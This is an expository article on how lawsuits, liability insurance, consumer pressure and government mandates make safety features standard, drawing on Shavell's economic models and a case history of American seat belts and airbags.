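# Lawsuits, insurance and legislation as routes to safety features in new technologies

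## How a safety feature becomes standard, and how to tell what made it so

A safety feature is a part or property of a product that exists mainly to make accidents rarer or less severe. Examples include shields that keep lawnmowers from throwing stones, medicine caps that small children cannot open, and switches that cut the power to a slicing machine when someone lifts the guard. Many began as an extra from one manufacturer and ended up on every unit sold. Injured people who sue, insurers, buyers and legislators can all cause this change, and scholars disagree about how much each has contributed. The question has come up again with artificial intelligence. Many of its harms are spread thinly across many people, appear late or are hard to trace to a cause, so whatever made airbags standard in new cars may not work as well against them.

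A safety feature typically goes from available to common to universal. It is available once at least one seller offers it, often on an expensive model or as a paid option. It is common when most new units have it but a buyer can still find one without it, and universal when every new unit has it. The parachute that lowers a whole light aircraft to the ground became available when Cirrus Design, an aircraft manufacturer, pioneered it. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, credit the parachute with much of the company's rise to bestseller among four-seat, single-engine planes. These stages describe only new sales. Old units stay in use for years, so a feature can be universal among new cars and still missing from many of the cars on the road.

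### The four channels

Four channels can move a feature from one stage to the next: liability, insurance, consumer pressure and mandate. *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (Shavell, 2003) sorts legal methods by when they apply, what form they take, and whether a private person or the state initiates them. The table below extends that scheme to insurers and buyers and adds the information each party works with.

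| Channel | Who acts | When | With what information | With what sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | An injured person, through a court | After harm | The victim's knowledge of the injury, and whatever the lawsuit uncovers about the product | Damages |
| Insurance | An insurer | Mostly before harm, on sale or renewal of a policy | Claims records, questionnaires, inspections | A higher premium, a condition, an exclusion or a refusal to insure |
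| Consumer pressure | Buyers, campaigners, publishers of safety ratings | Before harm if test results exist, otherwise after a publicized accident | Press reports, ratings, word of mouth | Lost sales or a lower price |
| Mandate | A legislature or agency | Before sale or use | Official tests, accident data, reports from firms | A ban on sale, a recall, a fine, occasionally prison |

The sharpest difference between liability and a mandate is timing. In Shavell's example, an inspector can fine a hotel for lacking sprinklers even if it never has a fire, but a guest can claim damages only after one. Waiting for harm makes sense when officials know less about a danger than the people who create it, because the harm itself is evidence. It makes less sense when officials know more, such as when an agency has learned that an insecticide causes cancer but the people using it haven't.

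Consumers can put severe pressure on a company without any official acting. Seven people died in 1982 after taking contaminated capsules of the painkiller Tylenol, and Polinsky and Shavell report that Tylenol's market share fell from 35 percent to 5 percent. It recovered to 24 percent after the maker introduced tamper-resistant packaging and gave away coupons for free Tylenol. But buyers act on their beliefs, which may be wrong. Audi's American sales dropped from 74,000 cars in 1985 to about 23,000 in 1988 because of reports of sudden acceleration, which a government study then attributed to the drivers. Buyers also respond weakly when losses are small, rare, late, concealed or hard to connect to a product.

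### What an injured person has to prove

Liability in the United States comes mainly from tort law, the rules under which someone who suffers a wrongful injury can claim money from the person or firm responsible. State judges developed most of it case by case. In a negligence claim, the plaintiff (the person who sues) must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused an injury that courts recognize, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023). Under strict liability, whoever causes the harm pays, however careful they were. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) describes negligence as the dominant rule, with strict liability applied mainly to especially dangerous activities such as the use of explosives.

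Defective products are a large exception, at least on paper. In 1963 the Supreme Court of California ruled in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* that manufacturers must pay for injuries from defective products regardless of fault. Almost every state adopted a version of the rule within years, according to *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations* (Clune, 2024). The defect may be a flaw in one badly made unit, an inadequate warning, or a flaw in the design, which affects the whole product line. Suits over missing safety features usually fall under design defects. A New Jersey Courts jury instruction gives the example of a food slicer with no interlock, whose blade kept running after the user removed the guard to wipe it clean.

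States differ on how a plaintiff must prove a design defect. Under the consumer-expectations test, the jury asks whether the product was more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect. Under the risk-utility test, the jury weighs the product's dangers against its usefulness, and many states also require a reasonable alternative design, meaning a feasible safer version that would have avoided the harm. Clune counts sixteen jurisdictions that require both risk-utility weighing and an alternative design, and seven states that keep the classic consumer-expectations test. Most others combine or modify the two tests. Critics call the consumer-expectations test vague, but Clune argues that courts have made it more rigorous over time and that requiring an alternative design brings back the hurdles of a negligence suit. The tests may differ less in practice than in doctrine, since a survey Clune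 cites found that plaintiffs in pure consumer-expectations states almost always offered an alternative design anyway.

A plaintiff can most easily prove that a safer design is feasible when a competitor already sells it, so lawsuits over a missing feature probably cluster after the feature has become available. These lawsuits may push the remaining manufacturers to adopt the feature, but they are also partly a result of its spread.

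The plaintiff must also prove causation, which means that the injury would not have happened without the defect and that the link between them is direct enough for a court to accept. If the defect is a missing feature, the plaintiff must show that the feature would have helped in this particular accident. Where the cause is uncertain, courts have traditionally applied a 50 percent threshold, as Shavell explains. A defendant pays in full if it was more likely than not the cause, and otherwise pays nothing.

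A plaintiff who wins receives compensatory damages, which cover the loss and sometimes pain and suffering. If the conduct was egregious, the court may add punitive damages. Lawyers usually justify these as punishment, but Shavell offers an economic reason: if a firm pays for only one in four of the injuries it causes, because victims cannot identify it or do not sue, damages of four times the harm restore its incentive to take care. But large awards do little to deter a judgment-proof firm, which cannot pay the full damages it might owe.

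Many claims end in a settlement, in which the defendant pays an agreed sum and the plaintiff drops the case, commonly with no admission of fault. The lawsuit has then cost the firm money, but no court has found the design defective, so there is little record for judging later whether the suit changed the product. Litigation is also an expensive way to get money to victims. A plaintiff's lawyer commonly receives around a third of the award in some kinds of case, according to CALI's *A 21st-Century Overview of Tort Law*, a casebook chapter. Shavell's dictionary entry *liability for accidents* (2008) cites estimates that both sides' administrative costs total a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim.

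### Premiums, exclusions and moral hazard

Firms that fear lawsuits can buy liability insurance. The threat of damages then affects them mainly through the terms of the policy, including the premium, which is the price of cover, and any exclusions, which are clauses that remove some type of loss from the policy. For example, a household policy may pay for fire but not for flood.

Suppose a factory has a 1% chance each year of causing a $1 million accident. An insurer that can observe the factory's precautions and charges only for expected losses will set a premium of about $10,000 a year. A device that halves the risk cuts the premium by $5,000 a year, so the owner will install it if it costs less than that per year. Shavell shows that in this situation insurance preserves the incentive to take care.

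If the insurer cannot tell whether the device is installed, the premium is the same either way, and a fully insured owner has little financial reason to buy it. This is moral hazard, the drop in care that follows when someone else bears the cost of an accident. Insurers typically respond by covering only part of the loss, which preserves some of the incentive. Many countries delayed the sale of liability insurance for decades for fear of moral hazard, and the Soviet Union did not allow it. Advocates of regulation by insurance instead expect insurers to reduce harm by pricing, inspecting and setting conditions, which depends on whether insurers can observe care at a reasonable cost.

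### Naming a device or setting a level

A mandate can name a device, as a rule requiring sprinklers in hotels does, or set a level of performance and leave the means to the firm, as an emissions limit does. In practice, regulators choose points in between. A Mercatus Center paper describes a spectrum, and one of its authors often heard at the Federal Aviation Administration that the purest performance standard is "Be safe." In slides on regulatory design, the regulation scholar Cary Coglianese puts liability near that end too, grouping it with general duties, which target the ultimate problem and prescribe no particular step. American car rules lean toward performance. The U.S. Code defines a motor vehicle safety standard as a minimum standard of performance, and its *Standards* section requires each one to be practicable and objective.

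Performance rules let firms find the cheapest solution, but that flexibility has drawbacks. *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (Coglianese, The Regulatory Review, 2017) gives examples. American regulators first required medicine containers to resist children without testing whether adults could open them. Many adults struggled to open the bottles and then left them open, which raised the risk of poisoning. Volkswagen evaded a performance limit on nitrogen oxides for seven years. A rule that requires a particular device is easier to check, but it can lock in a device that engineers would soon have improved on.

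The distinction also affects how to read adoption figures. The link between a rule and the spread of a device is fairly clear when the rule names the device. A performance rule lets firms choose among several ways to comply, so cost or buyers' tastes may have decided which device spread.

A federal mandate can also weaken liability, because federal law can bar state lawsuits that conflict with it, a doctrine called preemption. The Congressional Research Service notes that a statute may displace state tort law entirely or leave parts of it intact, depending on how Congress drafts it.

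### The problem of proof

Suppose several people each lose an eye to stones thrown by lawnmowers, and they sue. Newspapers report the trial, an agency opens an inquiry, insurers raise their premiums, and five years later every new mower has a shield. Lawyers, journalists, regulators and insurers could all claim credit. To judge their claims, we need to know the counterfactual, or what would have happened without the lawsuit, the insurance policy or the rule.

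Polinsky and Shavell apply this test strictly to product liability, counting only the safety it adds to what buyers and regulators would have brought about anyway. Their example is electronic stability control, which helps a car resist skidding. Manufacturers were fitting it to many cars before a federal requirement took full effect, apparently because buyers wanted it, so liability may have added nothing. But the press report Polinsky and Shavell rely on dates from 2009 and mentions that a mandate was coming by 2012, so some manufacturers may have been complying early rather than responding to buyers.

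The mower shield is their example of the reverse case, in which buyers do not understand the benefit, regulators have not acted, and the threat of a design-defect suit might lead manufacturers to add the feature. They concede that the ignorance that misleads buyers and regulators could mislead a court too. They also point out that lawsuits can alert the press and regulators to a danger. When that happens, subtracting the effects of markets and rules from the total understates liability's effect, because the lawsuit helped to produce those other effects.

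Counting verdicts does not show whether liability made a safety feature standard. In Shavell's basic model of negligence, every firm takes due care, so no court ever finds one negligent. Successful suits could therefore be rare either because the threat of liability is very strong or because it is empty.

Researchers have several kinds of evidence, each with its own weaknesses. Economic theory works out what a firm would do under stated assumptions. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, finds that either liability or regulation can outperform the other and that using both is generally better. This helps researchers know what to look for, but the best approach for a particular product depends on how often injurers escape suit and how little the agency knows, and the theory doesn't estimate either.

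Case histories can show how a safety feature came to be adopted, including what engineers knew, what managers feared, and which memo came before which decision. They are the best evidence that someone involved had a particular lawsuit or rule in mind. But they are a skewed sample, because writers are drawn to features that were adopted after a fight and seldom to those that spread quietly or never spread. Participants also tend to remember their own part as decisive.

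A natural experiment compares places or products affected by a change in the law with similar ones that were not. If injuries fall from 10 to 9 per thousand in a state that has just limited damages, and from 10 to 7 in a neighboring state that has not, the limit may have caused two extra injuries per thousand. The comparison fails if the first state changed its law because its trend was already different. It can also miss an effect on product design, because a manufacturer that sells one model in all fifty states will design it with the whole country's lawsuits in mind, and the states will then show no difference.

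Trends without a comparison group are weaker evidence still. The legal scholar George Priest examined accident rates in the 1970s and 1980s, when product suits multiplied, and found no discernible effect. Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge that his figures covered broad categories of accident, many unrelated to defective products, so they could have hidden a modest improvement. They still regard the study as suggestive, reasoning that a large improvement would have been visible unless product-related accidents were a small share of the total.

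Adoption figures, the share of new units with a feature in each year, show how much was left to do when a rule arrived. Suppose 70 percent of new cars have a device when a mandate takes effect, and the share had been rising by ten points a year. On that trend, every new car would have had the device in three years, so the mandate may have brought full adoption forward by only that long. But the last buyers are often those who care least or can afford least, so without a rule the share might have stalled at 85 percent. Some of the 70 percent may also come from manufacturers who added the device because they expected the rule. Adoption figures also can't separate fear of lawsuits from the wish to please customers, since both would raise the share before any mandate.

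### Diffuse, delayed and hard-to-attribute harm

The channels work best on an accident that is sudden, serious and easy to explain. Three kinds of harm depart from that pattern.

Diffuse harm is spread so thinly over many people that few have reason to sue. A fuel pump that delivers slightly less than it shows may cost a town's drivers a large sum in a year, but each driver only a few cents. Nobody sues over a loss smaller than the cost of suing, even, Shavell points out, where a precaution costing a hundredth of the harm would have prevented it. Class actions, which join many small claims in one suit, partly solve this problem. But for pollution that affects millions of people continuously, Shavell judges that even class actions would probably cost more than the alternatives if courts had to measure each victim's loss.

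Some harms appear long after the act that caused them. Skin cancer, for example, can appear decades after regular sunbed use. By then the salon may have closed and its records may be gone. When the sunbeds were in use, customers saw no injuries that might have kept them away, and insurers had no claims on which to base their premiums.

Harm is hard to attribute when it has several possible causes that the victim cannot tell apart. Suppose someone eats at three restaurants in a day and wakes with food poisoning. The injury is prompt and serious, and one of the restaurants may well have caused it. But if all three are equally likely to be the cause, each falls below the 50 percent threshold for liability and none pays. Courts have sometimes imposed proportional liability instead, making each defendant pay according to the probability that it caused the harm. Shavell shows that this can restore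 the incentive to take care if the court can estimate the probabilities.

The three kinds often occur together. An invisible, odorless carcinogen in the air can do a little harm to each of many people, long after they were exposed and from a source nobody can trace, and the victims may not know they have been harmed. Shavell suggests that the state may then be better placed to enforce safety than the people at risk. Such harm is also hard to study, because accident statistics miss injuries that nobody has connected to a product. A researcher may be able to show that a safeguard spread, but not that it helped.

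## Economic theory of when liability, insurance and regulation work

Economists usually judge liability, insurance and regulation by whether they lead companies to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. A company that expected to pay for all the harm it caused would take those precautions on its own. Much of the theory is about why companies expect to pay less than that, and which of the three can compensate for this.

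### Shavell's four determinants

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares liability with regulation, meaning mandates that apply before any harm occurs. Shavell argues that the better choice depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay, whether anyone will sue, and what each system costs to run.

Liability works better than regulation when the injurer knows more about the risk than an agency does. Shavell gives the example of someone felling a backyard tree that might hit the neighbor's garage, since no agency could know much about that particular tree. Regulation works better when the right precaution is common knowledge, as with the pasteurization of milk, or when judging the risk requires epidemiologists or ecologists.

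The owner of the garage also knows whom to sue and for how much, and the person with the saw can probably pay. But hotel fires and dam collapses can easily cost more than the responsible firm owns, and someone with lung cancer may never learn whether the cause was the workplace, medical X-rays or neither. The threat of damages is weak in such cases, but a mandate binds a firm regardless of its wealth and whether or not anyone would sue.

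Liability tends to cost less to administer than regulation, because courts act only after someone suffers harm. If a precaution removed a danger completely, the threat of liability would cost nothing to administer, while an agency would still have to pay inspectors. But each lawsuit is expensive, so this advantage shrinks when harm is frequent or hard to prove.

Shavell thinks society's choices roughly fit this scheme, since it leaves ordinary accidents mainly to the courts, while agencies closely regulate many health and environmental hazards. He calls the fit very approximate and accepts that interest groups also shape the law.

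### A $3 million precaution

Suppose a chemical plant has a 1% chance each year of an accident that would do $1 billion of harm to its neighbors. For $3 million a year, the owner could cut that chance to 0.2%, which would reduce expected harm by $8 million a year, from $10 million to $2 million. Under strict liability, an owner who is certain to pay for all the harm immediately would save the same $8 million in expected damages, and so would buy the precaution. The table shows what happens when the owner expects to pay less, or later, using a discount rate of 7% a year for late payment.

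| The owner's situation | Expected damages without the precaution | Expected damages with it | Saving | Saving if courts award four times the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays in full, at once | $10m | $2m | $8m | $32m |
| Has only $200m to lose | $2m | $0.4m | $1.6m | $1.6m |
| Has a 25% chance of liability | $2.5m | $0.5m | $2m | $8m |
| Pays 20 years later | $2.6m | $0.5m | $2.1m | $8.3m |
| All three problems together | $0.13m | $0.03m | $0.10m | $0.10m |

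With ordinary damages, only the first owner buys the precaution. The others turn down something worth more than twice its price.

The company with $200 million in assets is judgment-proof for most of the $1 billion harm, so it multiplies the 0.8-point drop in risk by only $200 million. It would need at least $375 million at stake for the precaution to pay for itself. Shavell notes that individuals and firms often pose risks well above their assets. Companies can also limit the assets they expose to liability. When Congress effectively removed the dollar limits on liability for oil spills in 1990, Royal Dutch/Shell and Elf Aquitaine announced that they would curtail American shipments in their own vessels.

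When a firm is judgment-proof, courts can also hold liable someone with more money and some control over the firm, such as a parent company or a lender. Legislators can require firms to hold a minimum level of assets, but Shavell warns that this also excludes some small firms whose activity is worth its risks.

The owner with a 25% chance of liability can afford to pay, but three times in four nobody will trace the harm to the plant or win a case over it. Fourfold damages restore this owner's full incentive, but they do nothing for the owner with $200 million, who already stands to lose everything. Shavell (2000) notes in *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance* that the company must also own at least the harm divided by the probability of liability, which here is $4 billion. A company worth $1 billion could pay for all the harm but not for the multiplied damages,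 so its saving would stay at $2 million.

Courts must also know roughly how often injurers escape liability. If they quadruple damages against an owner who is always held liable, that owner will pay up to $32 million for a precaution worth $8 million. Shavell would therefore allow extra damages for conduct such as dumping toxic waste at night, but not for harm that everyone can see.

Delaying damages reduces their present cost to the owner. At a 7% discount rate, a dollar due in 20 years costs the owner about 26 cents today, and a delay of more than about 14.5 years makes the precaution unprofitable for the owner. Courts could correct this by adding interest at the same rate. If the harm itself occurs 20 years later, society may reasonably discount it too, but perhaps at a lower rate. At 3%, the precaution would still be worth $4.4 million to society, well above its cost.

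A negligence rule wouldn't change any of these decisions. An owner who took the precaution would spend $3 million on it and owe no damages. Without it, the owner's expected damages would be $2 million, $2.5 million and $2.6 million in the three cases, so paying them would still be cheaper.

If the same $1 billion loss were spread over ten million people, each would lose $100. If suing costs $1,000 in fees and lost time, hardly anyone will do it for the money. If one victim in a thousand sues on principle, those 10,000 people collect $1 million in total, and the precaution saves the owner an expected $8,000 a year. The precaution would pay for itself only if at least 3.75 million people collected. With a damages multiplier large enough to make up the gap, someone who had lost $100 would receive $100,000. Awards that large would draw many more victims to court, making the multiplier far too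 high.

A class action could combine the claims, and is most likely to succeed when a single event has injured everyone in the same way. An agency that mandates the precaution needs to know only that spending $3 million prevents $8 million of harm, and doesn't have to identify any victims.

### Combining a minimum standard with lawsuits

Shavell's formal model explains why a legislature might want both liability and regulation. Companies differ in *h*, the harm an accident would cause, and each knows its own *h*. A company spends *x* on care, which lowers the probability of an accident, *p(x)*. Ideally, each company would minimize *x + p(x)h*. Under liability, a company with assets *y* and a probability *q* of facing a suit instead minimizes *x + p(x)q* × min(*h*, *y*). It takes too little care if *q* is below 1 or *y* is below *h*, although care still increases with *h* until *h* reaches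 *y*.

The regulator in the model knows only how *h* varies across the industry and must set one standard for everyone. The best single standard is the level of care that suits a company of average danger. It makes safer companies spend too much on care and lets more dangerous ones spend too little.

When companies face both liability and regulation, each takes the level of care the standard requires or the level the fear of lawsuits would induce, whichever is higher. Shavell gives an example in which potential harm is spread evenly from $10,000 to $100,000 and the best standard, used alone, requires $86.12 of care. If companies have assets of $80,000 and victims sue 90% of the time, liability alone works better than regulation alone, and using both works better than either. With both in place, the best standard drops to $70. It affects only companies that would do less than about $13,000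 of harm, because liability leads the rest to take more care than the standard requires.

The result changes if assets are $60,000 and victims sue half the time. Fear of lawsuits then never leads a company to spend more than about $80 on care, so it adds nothing to the standard, which returns to $86.12. A regulator who sets a low minimum and relies on lawsuits to produce further care is therefore making a mistake if few victims will sue. The argument for using regulation and liability together applies to harms for which liability still has some deterrent effect.

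Shavell also considers a regulator who knows something about the danger that companies do not. If the danger is greater than companies believe, the regulator should raise the standard, and if it is much greater, regulation alone may be best. If companies overestimate the danger, a standard may be unnecessary.

*Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson, 1990) finds a role for both liability and regulation even if victims always sue and companies can always pay, because companies can't be sure what a court will count as negligent. Extra care reduces accidents and improves the odds that a court will find the company careful enough. If the legal standard is only slightly uncertain, companies take too much care to be on the safe side. If it is very uncertain, they take too little, because modest care may be enough to escape liability and a little more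 hardly changes the odds. The paper's 1987 draft gives genetic engineering as an example of a technology new enough for this to happen.

A mandatory minimum makes companies take more care, which helps if they were taking too little and makes matters worse if they were taking too much. In this model, liability and regulation are complements when the legal standard is very unclear, when further precaution is expensive, or when companies expect courts to be lenient. Otherwise Kolstad and colleagues would use only one of them. They suggest regulation alone when a successful suit is practically impossible, including when many people each suffer a loss too small to notice.

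Schmitz (2000), in *On the Joint Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, objects to both models. In the model based on legal uncertainty, a regulator could require the ideal level of care, which would make liability unnecessary. Shavell's result depends on courts failing to increase damages to account for injurers who escape liability. Schmitz shows that if courts did so and all companies were equally wealthy, either liability or regulation alone would always be best. Joint use can be better when wealth varies, because the standard sets the level of care for companies with few assets, while liability leads wealthy, dangerous companies to take more care than the standard requires. This argument seems stronger, since most industries contain both large and small firms. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* gives another reason for joint use, based on deaths and serious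 injuries that damages can only partly compensate.

These models treat compliance with a mandate as no defense in court. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, ask when compliance should be a defense. Courts sometimes mistakenly penalize safe companies, and that risk can keep useful products off the market. They argue that if a product benefits society much more than its maker, a regulator's finding that it is safe should reduce damages or bar suits entirely (full preemption). They think full preemption might suit vaccines and other drugs but not airplanes. The Supreme Court has ruled differently, letting federal approval bar suits over medical devices in *Riegel v. Medtronic* but not over drugs in *Wyeth v. Levine*.

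### Insurers as regulators

Insurance could correct the decision of the plant owner with $200 million. If the law requires full liability cover and the insurer can see whether the precaution is in place, the insurer will charge about $10 million a year without it and $2 million with it. The owner will then buy the precaution to save $8 million a year in premiums. The owner would probably not choose full cover voluntarily, because $8 million of the $10 million premium would cover damages it could never have paid.

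If the insurer cannot observe precautions, compulsory full cover weakens the owner's incentive to take them. The owner no longer has even $200 million at risk, and Shavell shows that forbidding insurance might then produce more care than requiring it. Partial cover preserves some of the incentive. In his example, a $1,000 device cuts the chance of a $100,000 liability from 10% to 7%. If a policy pays $60,000 of that liability, the policyholder must pay the other $40,000. Installing the device then saves the policyholder an expected $1,200, which is more than the device costs, so the policyholder installs it.

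In *Outsourcing Regulation*, Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012) argue that in some areas private insurers collect and use safety information better than government does, and could create better incentives. In a condensed version for the Cato Institute, they add that government regulators are not paid for performance. Insurers, by contrast, lose money when they misjudge a risk.

The argument is stronger for some of the insurers' tools than for others. *Regulation by Liability Insurance* (Baker and Swedloff) lists seven things liability insurers do that resemble regulation, starting with risk-based pricing. Car insurers charge more for models that crash more often, and they have millions of claims to calculate the difference from. But an insurer of fifty chemical plants like the one above would see an accident about every two years, and might need decades of claims to learn what the precaution was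 worth.

Underwriting, the decision about whom to cover and on what terms, gives insurers power over people who need a policy. Mortgage lenders require homeowners' insurance, and most states require drivers to carry liability insurance, so an insurer's refusal can keep someone from buying a house or driving legally. Insurers have less power over a company that can operate uninsured, because it may choose not to buy a policy.

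Insurers also design contracts. A deductible, which leaves the first part of a loss with the policyholder, is one form of partial cover, but limits and exclusions mainly protect the insurer. If a policy on the chemical plant pays at most $50 million, the $3 million device saves the insurer only $400,000 a year in expected claims, so the insurer has little reason to insist on it. Claims management involves investigating the causes of accidents and contesting doubtful claims. It can discourage carelessness if policyholders expect it, and it shows insurers how accidents happen.

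Insurers act most like a safety agency when they provide loss prevention services and research. Ben-Shahar and Logue point out that most home buyers cannot tell how well a house would withstand high wind, fire or an earthquake. An insurer that covers thousands of houses has a reason to find out and the records to do it. But its competitors can copy what it learns, and a customer who has followed its advice can take the improved house to a cheaper company. Insurers therefore have reason to spend less on prevention than it is worth to them collectively.

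The seventh activity is engaging with public regulators. Insurers may lobby for stricter building codes to reduce claims, but they can also have an interest in greater risk, because people buy insurance against things they fear. *The Dark Side of Insurance* argues that insurers can jointly profit from higher risk, and that ransom payments by cyber insurers help to finance further attacks.

The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied to the optimists in 2022. They accept that insurers fight moral hazard, but think most of this effort only offsets the carelessness that insurance itself causes. Suppose an uninsured factory would have a 1% risk of fire, full cover makes its owner careless enough to raise the risk to 3%, and the insurer's inspections bring it back to 1%. The factory is then no safer than it would have been without insurance. To substitute for regulation, insurance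 would have to push the risk below 1%, and Abraham and Schwarcz think insurers face daunting obstacles to doing that.

Their argument is strongest for policyholders who would have borne their own losses without insurance. A judgment-proof company is careless even when uninsured, so compulsory insurance can make it more careful if the insurer can observe its precautions and the policy limit is high enough. But a legislature has to impose that requirement, and an insurer charges only for claims it expects to pay, so it will not charge the plant owner for $100 losses that nobody sues over.

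### When buyers and agencies already demand safety

Product liability is a separate question because the potential victim is often the customer, who can refuse to buy. Shavell distinguishes three situations. If buyers know how dangerous each company's product is, they will pay more for a safer one, and companies take the right amount of care without liability. If buyers know only the average risk of a type of product, no company can charge extra for being safer, so liability is needed to make companies take care. If buyers also underestimate the average risk, they buy too much of the product, and strict liability corrects this by adding the expected cost of accidents to the price.

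Polinsky and Shavell argue that product liability may add little safety for widely sold products such as cars and prescription drugs, because press coverage already makes buyers fairly well informed about the risks and regulators add further pressure. They also discount two other benefits. Liability builds accident costs into prices, which informs buyers, but prices then include legal costs too and may deter people from buying products worth having. Damages compensate victims, but many already have health or other insurance that covers part of the loss. Getting money to victims through liability also involves high legal costs. They conclude that product liability may not be worth its cost for many widely sold products, though it may be where buyers are poorly informed and regulation is weak.

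The tort scholars John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky replied in the same year that the evidence comes nowhere near justifying such a retreat. They also argue that an analysis of only safety, prices and compensation is incomplete, because product liability also gives people a way to hold a manufacturer to account for wrongfully injuring them.

The second objection will not persuade anyone who judges law purely by its consequences, but the first matters whether or not one judges law that way. Polinsky and Shavell have shown that the extra safety could be small, but neither side has measured it across products. Much therefore depends on who bears the burden of proof. People who want to abolish an existing right to sue would ordinarily have to show that little safety would be lost, while people who want to create a new right would have to show that it would add some safety.

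Their argument about market pressure is also limited to buyers who risk injury from what they buy, as Shavell's own analysis implies. The chemical plant endangers neighbors who are not its customers, and the people who buy its chemicals have no reason of their own to pay more for a safer plant.

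## Case history of seat belts and airbags

Federal mandates eventually put seat belts and airbags in every new American car. Buyers could order seat belts almost twenty years before they were required in 1968. The airbag mandate took 29 years, from the first federal notice in 1969 to the final deadline in 1998. During that time, the government withdrew the rule, and a lawsuit by insurers brought it back.

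### Seat belts before and after the 1966 Act

Nash Motors offered lap belts in 1949, and Ford promoted them in a safety package for its 1956 models. Chevrolet outsold Ford that year, and much of the industry concluded that safety did not sell. One year's sales are weak evidence for this, since buyers choose cars for many reasons, but the belief lasted. Mashaw and Harfst's 2017 history of federal car safety regulation, *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference*, describes the belief as common when Congress first regulated cars in 1966.

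State legislatures did more than buyers to get seat belts into cars. Wisconsin passed a law in 1961 requiring front seat belts in new cars, and other states followed. By about 1964 American manufacturers were fitting front lap belts as standard, probably because that was simpler than building different cars for different states. Fear of lawsuits explains little of this, because courts did not yet generally hold manufacturers responsible for how well a car protected people in a crash.

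In *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965), the lawyer Ralph Nader accused car manufacturers of neglecting known ways to protect people in crashes. The first chapter, on the Chevrolet Corvair, drew on lawsuits that injured people had brought against General Motors (GM). A Senate subcommittee was already holding hearings on car safety, and they became national news when it emerged that GM had hired detectives to investigate Nader. GM's president apologized to the subcommittee in March 1966. *The Seat-Belt Story* (2001), a lecture outline from the Center for Public Health Law, lists Nader and the insurance industry among the interest groups active before Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act in 1966. Lawsuits helped the bill indirectly by giving Nader documented cases, but the scandal over the detectives probably did more to speed its passage.

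The Act passed unanimously. It created the agency that became the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and gave it power to set minimum safety standards for new cars. Congress wanted the first standards by the end of January 1967 and told the agency to base them on existing ones. One of the first standards, Standard 208, required lap and shoulder belts in new cars from 1968. For front lap belts, the mandate mostly confirmed what state laws had already achieved. It probably made more difference to shoulder belts, which few American cars had.

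In the early 1980s, only 14 percent of Americans regularly wore seat belts, according to *When New Seat Belt Laws Drew Fire* (Roos, 2020).

### The ignition interlock

Low belt use led the agency to look for passive restraints, which protect people without any action on their part. An airbag inflates when a sensor detects the sudden slowing of a crash. An automatic belt is attached to the door and moves into place when the door closes. In 1969, the agency proposed requiring passive restraints. The rule then changed so often that Justice White (1983), in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm*, counted about 60 official notices. The table shows the main decisions.

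| Year | Decision on passive restraints | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | Adds passive protection to Standard 208 | Department of Transportation |
| 1972 | Requires it for all front seats after August 1975, and allows belts with an ignition interlock until then | Department of Transportation |
| 1976 | Suspends the requirement and proposes a trial with up to 500,000 cars | Secretary William Coleman |
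| 1977 | Cancels the trial and requires passive restraints in large cars from model year 1982 and in all cars by 1984 | Secretary Brock Adams |
| 1981 | Delays the requirement, then withdraws it | Secretary Andrew Lewis |
| 1984 | Reinstates it in stages from model year 1987, unless enough states pass belt-use laws | Secretary Elizabeth Dole |
| 1991 | Requires airbags specifically, in all new cars from September 1997 and all new light trucks from September 1998 | Congress |

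The interlock prevented a car from starting until the people in front had fastened their belts. Ford asked for it in 1970 as an alternative to airbags, according to *The Ability of Automakers to Introduce a Costly, Regulated New Technology* (Abeles, 2004). The agency opposed the idea but gave way under political pressure after Ford officials met President Nixon.

Manufacturers also challenged the passive-restraint rule in a federal appeals court. In *Chrysler v. Department of Transportation* (1972), the judges accepted that the agency could require technology that was not yet fully developed, but found its crash test too imprecise to meet the Act's demand for objective standards. White's opinion describes the ruling as a win for the agency, while Mashaw and Harfst describe it as a defeat, and both are partly right. The flaw in the test affected airbags and automatic belts but not the interlock,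 so manufacturers fitted interlocks to their 1974 models.

Drivers hated the seat-belt interlocks that a mandate had made common. Mashaw told Roos that Congress received more letters about the interlock than about the "Saturday Night Massacre", when Nixon had the Watergate prosecutor fired. Supporters estimated that interlocks might save 10,000 lives a year, but in 1974 Congress yielded to consumer pressure and banned any standard that required them or even accepted them as a way to comply. It also limited belt buzzers to eight seconds and gave itself a veto over future passive-restraint rules. Fear of a second backlash influenced later decisions about airbags.

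GM tried selling airbags as an option on some of its larger cars in model years 1974 to 1976. It had tooled up to make more than 100,000 but sold only a little over 10,000. Dealers partly blamed the price of $225 to $315. John DeLorean, a former GM executive, argued that GM's usual costing method would have put the price at about $100. GM also did little to market the airbags, so the poor sales may have been due more to how GM sold them than to a lack of interest among buyers.

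### How insurers revived the mandate

When Adams reinstated the rule in 1977, NHTSA expected manufacturers to fit airbags in 60 percent of new cars and automatic belts in the rest. By 1981, manufacturers planned to use automatic belts in about 99 percent, mostly a type that people could easily detach and leave off. The department then withdrew the rule, arguing that it would cost about $1 billion and might not make many more people wear belts. A year earlier, NHTSA had estimated that passive restraints in every car would save 9,000 more lives a year.

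State Farm, a large car insurer, and the National Association of Independent Insurers sued the agency. They asked the courts to decide whether it had given adequate reasons for changing its mind, which American law requires of federal agencies. They did not seek damages. In June 1983, in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*, all nine Supreme Court justices agreed that the agency had not given adequate reasons, because it had never considered requiring airbags alone. They reasoned that even if people would detach the belts, that did not justify giving up on airbags. Five of the nine also thought the agency had dismissed the benefits of detachable belts too quickly.

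The U.S. Supreme Court's opinion described the industry's campaign against the airbag as "the regulatory equivalent of war". But the Court sent the question back to the agency rather than ordering anyone to install airbags. The agency could have withdrawn the rule again if it gave better reasons.

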